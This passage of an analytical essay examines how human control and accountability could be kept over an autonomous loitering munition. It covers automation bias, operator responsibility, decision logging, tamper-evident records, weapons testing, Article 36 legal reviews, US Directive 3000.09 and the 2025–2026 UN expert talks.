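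Kahn and colleagues conclude that cadets have better calibrated trust in AI than the public, and suggest that military education may be part of the reason. The cadets were also better at the task, which may be a simpler explanation for some of the difference. In the practice round, they identified 77% of the aircraft correctly, while the public identified 52%, about what guessing would achieve. People who can do a task have less reason to change their answers, as Douer and Meyer's model predicts. That doesn't explain why cadets responded to the adviser's testing, so training or greater knowledge of AI may have helped too. The public also took the survey in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, after many more people had used AI.

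Either explanation suggests that armies should teach officers to identify vehicles without the software's help. An officer who can tell a harvester from a tank in a poor image can check the munition's label against their own judgment, and a warning about automation bias can't replace that skill.

Better machines may make the problem worse. Kahn and colleagues cite a review that found people made more automation bias errors with systems that were constantly accurate than with systems whose accuracy varied. If the munition is right 99 times in a row, the officer may be inattentive on the hundredth. Drivers can also lose skill when they rarely have to drive. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues suggest that a car that detects such a lapse could regain the driver's attention or move to a safe fallback state. Similarly, the munition could stop selecting targets and circle if the officer didn't respond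 to a routine prompt, but the officer might start dismissing frequent prompts by reflex.

### Whether operators feel responsible

A person can be responsible without feeling it, but an officer who doesn't feel responsible may take less care. In the factory experiment, students rated their own contribution lower when they worked with the more accurate machine. On a scale from 1 to 7, the average fell from 4.9 to 3.9 among students with the easier task and from 4.3 to 2.5 among those with the harder one. Their ratings varied in much the same way as their measured contributions.

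The strongest intermediate influence on how responsible they felt, however, seems to have been how good they thought the machine was, ahead of both their actual contribution and their opinion of their own skill. Praising the munition's accuracy when training officers might therefore make them feel less responsible, even if they contribute as much as before.

Douer and Meyer also asked how responsible another person using each machine would remain for the process. These ratings fell with the better machine too, from 5.9 to 5.0 or 4.3, depending on how difficult the rater's own task was. This is mildly encouraging for anyone worried about moral crumple zones, since the students took the machine's quality into account when judging the human's responsibility. But they had just done the job themselves, and nothing had gone badly wrong. Relatives of someone killed by a munition, or a general anxious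 to protect a weapons programme, might judge an operator more harshly.

*Influence of AI Behavior on Human Moral decisions, Agency, and Responsibility* describes a test in which military cadets played drone operators and decided whether to attack when enemies were present and civilians might be at risk. Each cadet worked without AI support, with an aggressive AI, and with a conservative AI. The AI's advice influenced their decisions in the morally difficult cases, and they reported less responsibility when working with either AI. But an indirect measure of agency, the sense of causing what happens, rose in the morally difficult cases. So the cadets' lower reported responsibility doesn't show that they had become indifferent to those decisions.

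If the AI influenced the cadets, their reports may have been partly accurate about causation, but they would be wrong to infer that they were less to blame. A cadet who could have refused an aggressive recommendation, and knew that civilians were nearby, remains responsible for accepting it. The case is different if the cadet had no time or information to assess the recommendation, because the cadet would then also lack ability.

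Influence can last beyond a single recommendation. In *Robots in the moral loop* (Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues, 2025), 62 military cadets worked for three months with an adviser in a realistic command centre. The adviser was a robot for 41 of them and a human who provided identical support for the other 21. The robot's advice changed some cadets' choices in a moral dilemma. Most of these cadets changed their choices again, often back to their original choice, after a recommendation to put the protection of civilians first.

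The cadets gave moral reasons for their choices, citing consequences, duties to protect people, trust in their teammate and personal values, but the order in which they heard the recommendations still mattered. Tossell and colleagues recommend that an AI adviser present competing values together and make the trade-offs clear. For the munition, the screen could show the military value of an attack beside the expected civilian harm before offering any recommendation. Like most explanations, this display belongs in the planning stage, when the officer can still change the area or the hour, or decide not to launch.

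## Records that link outcomes to human decisions

If the munition kills a farmer, an investigator will want to know who chose the field, what they knew about the weapon and whether anyone could have stopped it. An officer who had the ability and authority to control the munition may have used both well and still be unable to prove it. The last of the four Delft properties, explicit links, is meant to make such decisions visible. It has two parts:

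- **Forward link:** anyone who makes a decision with moral implications is aware at the time of the responsibility that comes with it, even if a machine will carry the decision out.
- **Backward link:** for any consequence of the system's actions, people can readily identify the human decisions that led to it.

The forward link applies to decisions by designers and policymakers as well as operators. An engineer makes such a decision when setting the certainty score above which the munition attacks without approval, perhaps years before anyone is hurt. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues also want machines to make people aware of their responsibilities during use. In their example, a car detects an accident, pulls off the road and reminds its driver of the duty to help the victims.

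Tracing requires only one person with the right understanding. Explicit links require more, because everyone whose decisions on design, deployment or use have moral implications must log those decisions for others to inspect. The Delft team also holds that without a readily identifiable link, tracing fails even if everyone involved decided responsibly. The team seems to confuse responsibility with proof, since an officer can be responsible for a decision that nobody logged. A complete log may also include people who never understood enough to deserve blame.

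### What to record

The team wants a log of all relevant human decisions but doesn't specify its format. For the munition, a useful record might contain the following:

| Entry | What an investigator could learn from it |
| --- | --- |
| Design choices, the reasons for them and the options rejected | Whether anyone knew of a weakness and accepted it |
| Training data and software version | Which vehicles the software had never seen, and whether the version that flew was the one that engineers tested |
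| Test results by vehicle type and terrain | What error rate the army had reason to expect |
| Area, time, target types and working agreement | Whether the munition stayed within its limits |
| Name and training of the person who authorised the launch | Who decided, and what they had learned about the weapon |
| Sensor data, and what the officer's screen displayed | What was in the field, and how much of it the officer could see |
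| Classification and certainty score | Whether the software mistook the vehicle for armour |
| Interventions, including late or failed ones | Whether anyone tried to stop the attack |

The system needs to record what the officer's screen showed as well as the raw video. An investigator who has only the raw video might see a farm worker at the edge of the picture and blame an officer whose display had cropped the worker out. Gubrud and Altmann (2013), in *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention*, propose saving the data presented to the operator together with a video of the operator's hands on the controls.

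Limits are easier to review if the record contains the reasons for them. *An Ethical Governor for Constraining Lethal Action in an Autonomous System* (Arkin, Ulam and Duncan, 2009) describes a governor whose rules are each stored in logical form, with a short and a long description in ordinary language and a flag showing whether the rule is active. If the munition's limits were recorded this way, an investigator could tell that the 500-metre distance from homes was in force and why someone had chosen 500 metres.

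### Arkin's responsibility advisor

Arkin's group also built a forward link into software. Its responsibility advisor, the companion program to the governor, is partly a reply to Sparrow. Arkin, Wagner and Duncan (2009), in *Responsibility and Lethality for Unmanned Systems*, agree with him that responsibility for these weapons must be clear, but think it can be if people accept it explicitly at every step. Before a mission, the operator has to do five things:

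1. Enter a name, military ID number and date of latest training, which the program checks against a military network.
2. Choose a mission from a list that a commander has approved.
3. Read the mission's obligations to use force, one at a time and in plain language, and confirm each of them. The program then displays news cases that raise similar ethical questions.
4. Read and confirm any prohibitions that have changed since the operator's training.
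5. Type their name to accept responsibility for the mission.

The design makes it easier to stop an attack than to force one. One person can stop an attack immediately, without giving a reason. To fire when the governor forbids it, two people must enter coded authorisations, and the operator must tick off every rule that the attack would break. The program also notifies lawyers in the US military and international authorities. Arkin and colleagues add that it may be wiser to leave out the override that permits firing, so that the system can err only by not firing.

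The logic of the override has a flaw that matters for the munition. If *G* is true when the governor permits an attack and *V* is true when the operator overrides the governor, the design combines them with an exclusive OR:

permission to fire = *G* ⊕ *V*

The weapon can fire if exactly one of the two is true. Suppose the governor permits an attack and the officer overrides it, so the weapon holds its fire. If the governor then detects a hospital and withdraws its permission while the override is still in place, only *V* is true, and the officer's order to stop has become permission to fire. The software could guard against this by clearing the override or asking for the two codes again. A simpler solution is to give the stop command its own variable, *S*, and the two-person authorisation another, *A*:

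permission to fire = (*G* or *A*) and not *S*

A log that stored *A* and *S* separately would also tell an investigator what the officer had been trying to do.

Arkin's group reported only a feasibility test. An experimenter played an inexperienced user preparing two missions, one based on fighters who had gathered in a cemetery and the other on a video of a helicopter crew killing a wounded man. The program displayed the relevant obligations and prohibitions for both missions. The group left for later experiments the question of whether the program makes users follow the laws of war more closely.

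### Advance control directives

The responsibility advisor works shortly before a mission. In *Meaningful Human Command*, Devitt proposes doing much of the thinking earlier. A commander would write an "advance control directive" that sets out how an autonomous system may act during a later period when no human can intervene. It is modelled on the advance care directive, in which patients state what treatment they want if they become unable to decide for themselves.

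Commanders would prepare a directive with lawyers, engineers and simulation experts. They would judge the system's decisions in simulations run at a human pace, slowed down for a fast system, such as one that shoots at incoming missiles, and sped up for a slow one, such as a submarine on a long patrol. The directive would state the missions and conditions it covers, the commander's goals and attitude to risk, and what the system must record. It would also separate the functions for which the manufacturer is responsible from the behaviour the commander has authorised.

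The munition's directive could contain instructions that no officer would have time to devise while it was in flight. A commander who had calculated the risk of false alarms might tell it to abandon the search after detecting more than five unarmoured vehicles, because that much traffic would mean the fields no longer matched the scouts' description.

Devitt cites extensive evidence that advance care directives in medicine fail to improve the outcomes that matter, because patients' conditions change quickly and the possibilities are hard to discuss in enough depth. She argues, however, that people can restrict a machine to a few functions, and that it can't change its mind about the agreement. But this rigidity is also a weakness. A doctor or relative can see that a patient's instructions no longer fit the situation, whereas a munition will follow an outdated directive unless someone has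 programmed it to recognise that the directive is out of date.

### Reconstructing a wrong strike

Suppose the munition hits a combine harvester and kills the driver. It was operating under the working agreement described earlier, with no limit on the number of unarmoured vehicles. The investigator has this record, with invented details:

| Time | Entry |
| --- | --- |
| 14 months earlier | A project manager approves training images taken in winter and spring. The reason given for not waiting until the harvest is the delivery date. |
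| 2 months earlier | Engineers freeze version 4.2. It mistakes 2% of civilian vehicles for armour in tests that include no harvesters. |
| 06:10 | A scout drone finds four armoured vehicles and no other traffic. |
| 07:55 | A commander assigns two munitions to one officer. |
| 08:40 | The officer sets the area, time and target type, and types their name to confirm that they expect no excessive civilian harm. |
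| 08:52 | The officer launches both munitions. |
| 08:58–09:10 | The first munition detects seven unarmoured vehicles. The screen displays the count. |
| 09:10:58 | The second munition dives at a tank. The officer watches its video until impact at 09:11:30. |
| 09:11:06 | The first munition classifies a vehicle as armour with 97% certainty, sends an image and dives. |
| 09:11:31 | The officer opens the image. |
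| 09:11:38 | The officer sends an abort command. |
| 09:11:42 | Impact. The abort command stopped working at 09:11:37. |

The investigator can establish from this that the munition kept to its area, its time limit and the terms of the working agreement. The officer recognised the mistake within seven seconds of opening the image, but had spent the previous 24 seconds watching another dive, as the agreement required. The abort came only one second too late. The commander had made the 24-second delay likely by assigning two munitions to one person.

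The record also leads back to the training images, which the manager approved to meet a deadline, knowing that they did not cover the harvest. The investigator could determine from the documents delivered with version 4.2 whether anyone warned the army.

The domain called for recent surveillance, but nobody had defined "recent", so it is unclear whether the scout's report, nearly three hours old at launch, qualified. Farmers often wait for the dew to dry before they harvest, so an empty field at 06:10 is weak evidence that it will be empty at 09:00. The investigator can't tell from the log whether the officer knew this. The officer's screen showed two videos, a map and a count of seven unarmoured vehicles. The count should have prompted a new judgement about civilian harm, but it is also unclear whether the officer noticed it.

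Time stamps help the investigator decide whether the officer is to blame, but the investigator still has to judge what a reasonable officer would have foreseen. Just Security's *Investigating Misconduct in War Is Already Difficult* predicts that this judgement will be one of the main difficulties in cases that involve AI. Harm to civilians isn't always unlawful, so investigators have to distinguish between permitted risks, accidents that nobody could reasonably have foreseen, and harm that someone should have foreseen and prevented.

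### Many hands and no reasons

At least five people contributed to the driver's death. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues discuss the "problem of many hands", in which it is unclear who is responsible for an outcome because several people contributed to it. They add a "problem of many things", because sensors, processors and software also influence one another. In the strike, the gap in the training images caused harm only in combination with old surveillance and an overloaded officer.

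Linking an outcome to a human decision is harder when a long time separates them. The online magazine Responsible Statecraft reports that the law professor Laurie Blank uses the term "temporal accountability collapse" for cases where the human mistake behind a wrong classification happens during training, years before the strike. A good record partly solves this problem, since the manager's note would still exist 14 months later. But many failures are omissions, which an investigator can identify only by comparing the log of what people did with a list of their duties. The investigator could attribute the absence of harvesters to a particular person only if the army had made one named tester responsible for checking that the tests covered every season.

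Sharing responsibility doesn't have to reduce anyone's blame. If the manager and the officer had both known that the munition might attack harvesters, each would be fully to blame for ignoring the danger. But the manager may have known only about the gap in the images, and the officer only that it was harvest time. Just Security argues that harm involving AI is more likely to come from collective failures, such as poor training or insufficient testing, than from one person's misconduct. It therefore calls for states to investigate their own responsibility as well as individual war crimes.

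An investigator who asks why the software mistook a harvester for an armoured vehicle will find a confidence score of 97% but no reason, because the software has the opacity that Matthias described in neural networks. Lieber Institute's *Legal Accountability for AI-Driven Autonomous Weapons* warns that this opacity complicates evaluation after an incident. The score is also easy to misread, because it measures how well the image fits what the model has learned, which may differ from how likely the target is to be there. In Devitt's example, a sensor reports 95% confidence that it has found an enemy truck, but the "truck" is a set of cardboard wheels.

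Arkin's group avoided the problem by using fixed rules. The munition's frozen software is a partial substitute, because engineers can rerun version 4.2 on the stored image and on altered copies. If the score falls from 97% to 30% when they remove the harvester's wide cutting bar from the image, they have probably found what misled the software. That would help them correct it, but the investigator still has to look at what people knew and tested to find out whether anyone should have expected the error.

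### When the evidence burns or belongs to the suspect

The munition destroys itself and everything stored on board when it strikes. Under Devitt's directives, a system hands over its record once it regains contact with its commander, which an exploded weapon can't do. Altmann (2024), in *Verification Is Possible*, suggests that such weapons transmit their data to the control station before they attack. The record would still lack the final seconds, when someone might have walked up to the vehicle.

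Communication often fails in the places where armies most want autonomy. As Transformer's *A false choice risks undermining action on autonomous weapons* explains, autonomous weapons can in theory operate where the signal is lost, and cheap ones are expendable. A munition that kept searching under jamming would leave no record of any strike it made while out of contact. The example munition abandons its search when jammed, but the link could still fail in the second after it classified a vehicle. A designer could therefore prevent it from diving until the control station confirmed that it had stored the image. This would delay strikes slightly and make jamming a more effective defence, and some armies would not accept those drawbacks in return for better evidence.

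Even a complete record usually belongs to the army that fired the weapon. Such records can be valuable because police and prosecutors often can't reach crime scenes in war zones, as Wells (2025) points out. But an army under suspicion has a motive to edit them. Changing the time of the abort command from 09:11:38 to 09:11:36 would make the munition appear to have ignored a valid command, shifting blame from the commander to the manufacturer.

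Gubrud and Altmann propose a way to detect such changes. Immediately after an attack, a recorder with published hardware and software would calculate a hash, a short code derived from the whole record. Altering even one bit of the record would change the code. The army would keep the record, while an international organisation would collect the code and the time of the attack. Months later, when the details no longer mattered to the fighting, the organisation could ask for the record and check it against the code. The army would give away no secrets in the meantime, because nobody can reconstruct the record from the code. Altmann expects the extra cost to be negligible, since armies already record their remotely controlled attacks.

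Gubrud and Altmann designed this scheme for remotely controlled weapons, to prove that a human had chosen each target. For the munition, the scheme would have to seal the limits that the officer set and the images the munition sent. A matching code would prove that nobody had changed the record since it was sealed, but not that the record was true or complete. Each operator would carry a physical key with an identity code but could lend it to someone else, and Gubrud and Altmann concede that it is difficult to prove who gave a command. Altmann says that the possibilities for cheating still need systematic study. An army could also claim to have lost the record, although the stored code would show that one had existed.

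The law of war doesn't specify what evidence states must collect, so they have wide discretion over their own inquiries. Some have adopted stricter policies. According to Devitt, Australia's system for controlling autonomous weapons requires an auditable trail of decisions. At a 2026 session of the Group of Governmental Experts, Mexico's delegate welcomed wording on explainability and traceability as a foundation for human control and accountability, according to an automatic United Nations transcript. But the September text left both words out. It is more for institutions than for designers to decide who may demand a record and what they may do with it.

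### What a signature proves

Arkin's operator and Devitt's commander both sign before an attack. A signature is good evidence that the signer knew others would hold them responsible, but much weaker evidence that they understood the weapon. The tracing condition requires both the knowledge and the understanding.

The reason is that officers who don't understand the weapon will sign too, if they can't launch it otherwise. Suppose that half of an army's officers understand the munition and that all of them sign. Anyone who picks a signed form at random still has only a 50% chance of finding an officer who understood. In general:

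odds of understanding after the evidence = odds before × (*u* / *n*)

Here *u* is the probability that an officer who understands would produce the evidence, and *n* is the probability that an officer who doesn't would produce it. If every officer signs, both are 1, so a signature leaves the odds unchanged. If the program instead asks each officer to predict what the munition would do in several scenes, one of which contains a harvester, the results could differ. If 90% of officers who understand pass and 20% of those who don't also pass, a pass multiplies the odds by 4.5, and the probability that the officer understands becomes about 82%.

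Devitt draws a similar lesson from medicine, where advance care directives carry more legal weight if patients were well informed and had sustained conversations with their medical team than if they had a single conversation. She warns against decisions made through "a box ticking ritual", and holds that a commander who received only partial information to suit someone else's agenda can't be morally responsible for the result. By that standard, the officer's signature carries less weight if nobody told the officer about the manager's decision to leave harvesters out of the training images, because the weapon the officer agreed to was different from the one that flew.

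It also matters whether officers can refuse to sign off on a mission. If nobody in an army has ever refused, either every mission was sound or officers had too much to lose by refusing. A record of refusals, with reasons and what happened to the officers afterwards, would help an investigator tell which. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues describe a civilian version of this problem, in which a manager has the final say over hiring but merely approves the software's recommendations.

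Arkin's group might reply that people can take on responsibility by agreeing to it, and for some kinds of responsibility this is true. Someone who guarantees a friend's loan must pay the bank if the friend defaults, without having done anything wrong. An officer could similarly agree to answer to an inquiry for whatever the munition does. But blame doesn't transfer by agreement, and Sparrow's objection that it is unfair to blame commanders for what they can't control applies even if they have signed a form accepting responsibility for everything. Such a form may simply make the officer easier to punish. Devitt calls otherwise sane soldiers who end up in the moral crumple zone "cooked apples".

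A fairer procedure would have several people sign, each for something they could control. Arkin and colleagues already want the people who write the rules of engagement, and those who translate them into code, to accept responsibility for that work. For the munition, the engineers would sign for the error rates and the list of common confusions, the commander for the number of munitions assigned to each officer, and the officer for the choice of field and hour and the response to what appeared on the screen.

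## Testing the properties and writing them into rules

Before an army buys the munition, someone has to check the claims made by the people who signed for it. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues set no pass mark for their four properties, so a reviewer has to decide what to measure and how much is enough. Other researchers have proposed ways to do this, and states have begun to put similar requirements into official texts.

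### Turning a value into something observable

A reviewer often can't look inside the machine, because the software is secret or because nobody can read a neural network's weights. The Glass Box method, which Andrea Aler Tubella, Virginia Dignum and co-workers proposed in 2019, gets around this by treating the machine as a black box and checking what goes in and what comes out. It has two stages:

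1. **Interpretation:** people translate a value into norms, and the norms into requirements that someone can observe.
2. **Observation:** a monitor compares the machine's inputs and outputs with those requirements and reports any violation.

Interpretation works much like the value hierarchy, but each step holds only in a stated context and has the form "X counts as Y in context C". For example, flying at 100 metres might count as respecting privacy over open fields, but not over a town.

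*Integrating Comprehensive Human Oversight in Drone Deployment* (Verdiesen, Aler Tubella and Dignum, 2021) applies the method to military surveillance drones that fly autonomously, as one part of a wider framework that also covers institutions. It starts from the values of accountability and human oversight. It uses only elements that people can observe before and after a deployment, so the method makes no assumptions about how the drone works inside or how much its operator knows about technology.

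Suppose a norm requires a commander to authorise every flight. Before take-off, the monitor can check for an order with a name, an area and a time. After the flight, it can compare the drone's track with the approved area. If the drone strayed, the commander has to explain why.

Most of the checks on a weapon have to happen before launch, and the rest have to run fast enough to stop an attack, because a check after the munition's flight comes too late for the farmer. A surveillance drone is an easier case. If it strays over a village, the army can delete the pictures and correct the fault before the next flight.

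Monitoring also depends on how well the observable requirement represents the norm. For example, the norm might be that the officer considers the risk to civilians, and the requirement that the officer opens the latest surveillance images within an hour of launch. An officer could meet this requirement without looking at the images, or fail it despite having studied them on a colleague's screen. The army could test how well the requirement matches the norm by occasionally asking officers what the images showed.

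### Kwik's five facets

The Glass Box method leaves open which values and norms to start from. The legal scholar Jonathan Kwik offers a possible list in *A Practicable Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control* (2022), which brings together many competing accounts of the idea. He divides control into five facets. The questions and evidence below apply them to the munition:

| Facet | Question about the munition | Evidence a reviewer could ask for |
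| --- | --- | --- |
| Awareness | Does the officer know how the munition behaves and what is in the fields? | Scores from exercises in which officers predict its behaviour; dated surveillance |
| Weaponeering | Do this weapon, its warhead and its settings suit the target? | Blast measurements; a note of the other weapons available and why the officer rejected them |
| Context control | Can people limit where, when and in what circumstances it attacks? | Trials of the boundary and clock, including under jamming |
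| Predictability | Can people foresee its effects well enough to judge them? | Error rates by vehicle type and season; forecasts compared with results |
| Accountability | Can somebody be made to answer for the attack? | A complete record, named decisions, and a body with the power to demand them |

Weaponeering is a military term for matching a weapon and its settings to the effect a commander wants. It adds the question of why the officer needed this munition, which the four Delft properties could miss because they are features of one system. The munition might do well on all four and still be the wrong choice if the officer also had a guided missile and a scout who could see the tank, because with the missile a person would choose the particular vehicle.

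A predictable weapon can still be a bad one. A munition that attacks every harvester it encounters is predictable to an officer who knows about the fault. A reviewer therefore needs the munition's error rates as well as evidence that officers can foresee its behaviour.

### What a test can measure

Engineers can test much of the moral operational design domain directly. They can fly the munition toward the domain's boundary, jam its navigation or let its time limit expire, and count how often it ends its search. They cannot test whether 500 metres is far enough from a clinic, because that depends on how much risk the army may impose on the patients, which people have to settle by argument.

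Reviewers can also test compatible representations, up to a point. They can show officers recorded scenes, ask what the munition will do next, and compare the answers with what it did. But somebody has to choose the scenes, and so decide which misunderstandings matter morally. Misjudging the munition's turning circle, for example, is less serious than wrongly believing it can recognise surrender.

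Ability may be the easiest property to measure. Suppose officers in realistic exercises face 60 dives they ought to abort. With one munition to watch, they abort 57 in time, or 95%, although with so few trials the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 86% to 99%. With two munitions, they abort 42, or 70%. A commander who has seen these figures has a strong reason to assign one munition to each officer. A reviewer can partly check authority by reading the orders, but can't learn from them whether an officer who aborts too often will lose the job.

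To test for explicit links, the army could stage an investigation. Engineers would plant a fault in an exercise, such as an out-of-date map, and give the record of the exercise to investigators who didn't know about the fault. If most of them traced the bad strike to the person who approved the map, the record would have passed a demanding test. Even with a signature, someone would still have to judge whether that person was aware of their moral responsibility when they approved the map.

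The hardest practical problem is testing the munition in enough of the situations it might meet. Suppose it might meet 12 types of civilian vehicle in four seasons, three kinds of weather and three kinds of terrain, which makes 12 × 4 × 3 × 3 = 432 combinations. To show with 95% confidence that the error rate in one combination is below 1%, engineers need about 300 independent trials without an error, since 0.99^300 is just under 5%. Testing every combination would take about 130,000 trials. Armies will therefore rely heavily on simulation, where the realism of the vehicles depends on how well engineers model them.

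Operational testing is meant to find what simulations leave out. Ordinary soldiers, rather than the engineers, use the weapon in conditions close to those of war, preferably against a team that tries to defeat it. For the munition, that team should be free to use farm sheeting, decoys and jammers. The UN disarmament research institute, UNIDIR, has prepared a catalogue of realistic scenarios on land, at sea and in the air, each with legal questions, according to UNODA, the UN's disarmament office. UNIDIR wrote them for legal analysis, but test planners could also use them and recreate some on a range.

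Some functions need more attention than others. Conn et al. (2025), in *An Approach for Assessing Autonomous and AI-Enabled Capabilities within Weapons Systems*, note that people generally accept autonomous path planning, while facial recognition of human targets is deeply controversial. They also warn that a focus on "lethal autonomous weapons systems" can leave other risky software unreviewed, including systems that only support human decisions. The program that shows the officer which fields are empty isn't a weapon, but it could cause a wrong strike as easily as the munition's own classifier.

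### Legal review under Article 36

Article 36 of the 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires a state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. The United States isn't a party to the Protocol, but it has required legal reviews of its own weapons since 1974.

The reviewers, usually military lawyers, first ask whether any treaty bans the weapon. They then ask whether it causes unnecessary suffering and whether it is indiscriminate by nature, meaning that nobody could direct it at a military target or limit its effects as the law requires. They judge the weapon by its normal or expected use, because almost any weapon can be misused.

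Reviewers can take the munition's expected use from its stated domain. They could find it lawful against armour in empty fields but unlawful in a town, and make their approval conditional on its staying within the domain. Without a stated domain, they would have to guess where officers will send it. Even if they approve the munition, a particular attack may still be unlawful, because proportionality depends on what is in the fields at the time.

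Lawyers can review an ordinary shell using tables of blast and accuracy, but to review the munition they need the engineers' error rates and enough technical knowledge to notice that nobody tested it on harvesters. The review and the testing therefore have to happen together. If the lawyers first see the munition after the army has signed the contract, the cheapest remedy will be a warning in the manual.

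Article 36 also has large gaps as a safeguard. It doesn't specify a method of review, and each state reviews its own weapons without having to publish the result. A government could therefore conduct a careless review, and outsiders might never find out.

### When the software changes

Test results and legal approval apply to only one version of the software. Suppose that version 4.2 mistakes 20 of 1,000 civilian vehicles for armoured vehicles. The engineers retrain it with pictures of harvesters, and version 4.3 also makes 20 mistakes on the same 1,000 vehicles. The error rate is still 2%, but if only five of the mistakes are the same, the other 15 are new. The officer's list of common confusions is then out of date, even though the error rate on the display hasn't changed.

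Engineers look for such changes with regression tests, which run the old and new versions on the same cases. These tests are quick because they use stored images, and they show every case on which the two versions differ, but they can't catch a new error on a vehicle that isn't in the images. After retraining, engineers therefore need some fresh field trials, and officers need to learn the new list before they use the new version.

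The munition doesn't learn in flight, so its makers at least know when it has changed, whereas the makers of a weapon that learns in use may not. The GGE on LAWS's draft of December 2025 would have required states to ensure that such a system could not "significantly" modify its mission parameters without human intervention, including through real-time machine learning. States would also have reviewed any modification that significantly affected how the weapon identifies, selects or attacks targets.

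The word "significant" leaves much to the judgment of whoever makes the change. Acheson (2026), in *GGE Informal Consultations Show Cautious Optimism and Remaining Concerns*, reports that observers at the talks worried about this wording, and that some wanted new training and technical support with every modification of an AI system. In September the chair said he was using "material" throughout because words like "substantially" were ambiguous, according to the automatic transcript of the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026). "Material" is hardly more precise, but an army could set its own rule, such as requiring a new legal review whenever the error rate for any vehicle type rises by one percentage point or a new type joins the list of common confusions.

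### Directive 3000.09

The United States has one of the most detailed national policies on autonomous weapons, the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, which was first issued in 2012 and replaced with a new version in January 2023. CNAS (2023), a think tank, reprinted the text with comments. The directive covers design, development, acquisition, testing, fielding and use. It explicitly includes guided munitions that can select targets automatically, so it would cover the loitering munition.

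The directive sorts weapons by who selects the target. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2024), a semi-autonomous weapon attacks only individual targets or specific groups that a human operator has selected. The United States told the UN experts that it defines weapons by function, chiefly by whether people can rely on them to select and attack targets, because technical levels of autonomy might soon be obsolete.

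The central requirement is that designers allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of ...". American officials have described "appropriate" as flexible, with no single level that suits every weapon. A tester can do little with that phrase, but the 2023 text also contains requirements that are much easier to check:

- The weapon must work as expected in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts and uses countermeasures.
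- It must complete its attacks within the time and area that the commander and operator intended, and otherwise stop or ask the operator before continuing.
- Trained operators must be able to understand its controls readily, see its status, and follow clear procedures for switching functions on and off.
- After changes to the software, testers must run regression tests on critical safety features and examine any new operating state.

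Senior officials must approve most autonomous weapons twice, before formal development and again before fielding. Exceptions include some supervised defences against attacks that come too fast for people to respond to. The deputy secretary of defence can also waive the senior review, but not the legal review, for urgent military need.

The directive is an internal order, not a statute, so the department can revise it without a vote in Congress. The 2023 text shows the requirements designers had to meet when it was issued, and a reviewer in late 2026 would need to confirm that it still applied unchanged. The department could also keep the testing requirements while reducing the number of people who carry out the tests.

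### What the UN experts agreed

The Group of Governmental Experts worked for three years on "elements" that a future agreement might contain. Under its December 2025 draft, states should keep a weapon's effects under control by restricting its types of target, its duration and area of operation, and the number of attacks it can make by itself. The number of attacks matters little when an officer launches one munition with a single warhead, but a great deal when the officer launches 20.

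The draft also called on states to test the weapons in realistic simulations, train operators in what the weapons can and can't do, provide understandable interfaces, and take measures against automation bias. Most of these measures were worded with "should". Acheson reports that several observers objected that legal reviews, testing and training ought to be obligations. In March, Stop Killer Robots' *Box IV* (2026) asked the Group to reword the section to make its requirements binding.

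States adopted the final text on 4 September. The chair summarised it a week later, according to the automatic transcript of the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. Besides the definition and the requirement of human judgement and control, the text specifies how people exercise that judgement and control. It also includes measures to reduce risk during a weapon's life and measures on responsibility and accountability.

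One late change affects testing. The December draft had states ensure that the people in charge of a weapon understood its capabilities, limitations and effects. On 3 September the chair explained that understanding is difficult to ensure, so the revised text required only that these things *can* be understood. The new wording is close to the tracing condition, which requires someone in a position to understand. But an army can satisfy it by providing a clear manual, even if nobody reads it. A reviewer could have tested the earlier requirement by examining the officers.

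In January, observers complained that the draft omitted previously agreed language on predictability, reliability and traceability. By July the language was back, with explainability added, and ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) listed it among the provisions that states must keep. On 3 September the chair retained a paragraph containing terms that he acknowledged some delegations did not accept as agreed legal language. These were probably the same terms, and he had added explanations of them. Human Rights Watch noted that the text that states adopted the next day omitted them.

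The chair had already removed another paragraph, which appears to be the December draft's provision against making or acquiring weapons that nobody could use lawfully. He explained that some states rejected "shall" because it sounded like a treaty, while "should" might weaken duties they already had. The references to design and development are gone too, so very little in the adopted text applies directly to designers. It can still affect them through procurement, which UNODA's page on the talks describes as the stage at which armies specify how people and machines will interact, conduct legal reviews and check that systems meet requirements. An army that wants sealed records or a working abort link can require them in the contract, regardless of what states agree in Geneva.

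The table compares these texts with the four properties:

| Property | US directive, 2023 | UN draft, December 2025 | UN text, September 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Moral operational design domain | Attacks stay within the intended time and area; otherwise the weapon stops or asks | Limits on target types, duration, area and number of attacks | Restricts systems that cannot comply with humanitarian law; drops the reference to ethical considerations |
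| Compatible representations | Readily understandable controls, visible status, training | Understandable interfaces, training, measures against automation bias | Use and expected effects can be understood; drops predictability and explainability |
| Ability and authority | "Appropriate" human judgement; clear procedures for deactivation | Responsible chain of command; timely deactivation or self-destruction | Requires human judgement and control, and specifies how people exercise them |
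| Explicit links | Senior approval; technology and data that relevant staff can audit | Individual accountability; internal investigation of incidents | Measures on responsibility and accountability; drops traceability |

All three texts cover the technical half of the moral domain better than the moral half. They set or imply limits on time and place, but none gives a method for deciding what people ought to do inside those limits. The Delft team wanted a log of every morally important decision, from the choice of training images to the launch, but none of the texts requires one. The directive comes closest to something a tester could use, because it describes how a weapon must behave when it can't complete an attack as intended.

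### Whether human control is a new standard

Hours before the Group adopted its text, Türkiye stated for the record that the references to control and human judgement "do not establish new legal standards" beyond existing humanitarian law. According to the automatic United Nations transcript, it added that nobody should read them as requiring constant, direct human control in every phase of a weapon's use. It also said that nothing in the report should oblige states to share source code or training data. If other states took the same view, an outside investigator could not rely on the report to obtain version 4.2's training images.

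Russia's position is similar in one respect. It told the preparatory meeting for the Review Conference that human control is important for compliance with the law, but that each state should decide what form that control takes. Reuters' *States reach agreement at autonomous weapons talks in Geneva* describes the text as non-binding and reports that the United States also sought flexibility on how people exercise judgement.

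Existing law may already require quite a lot, because people can't meet their obligations under it without judging an attack. If an officer launches the munition over fields that nobody has looked at, the officer has arguably failed to take feasible precautions, and no new rule is needed to establish that. States would probably disagree about the abort link. One government might argue that a careful judgement before launch is enough, and another that the officer must be able to stop the attack when refugees appear. A new standard could settle that question, but on Türkiye's reading, each state would keep answering it from its existing obligations.

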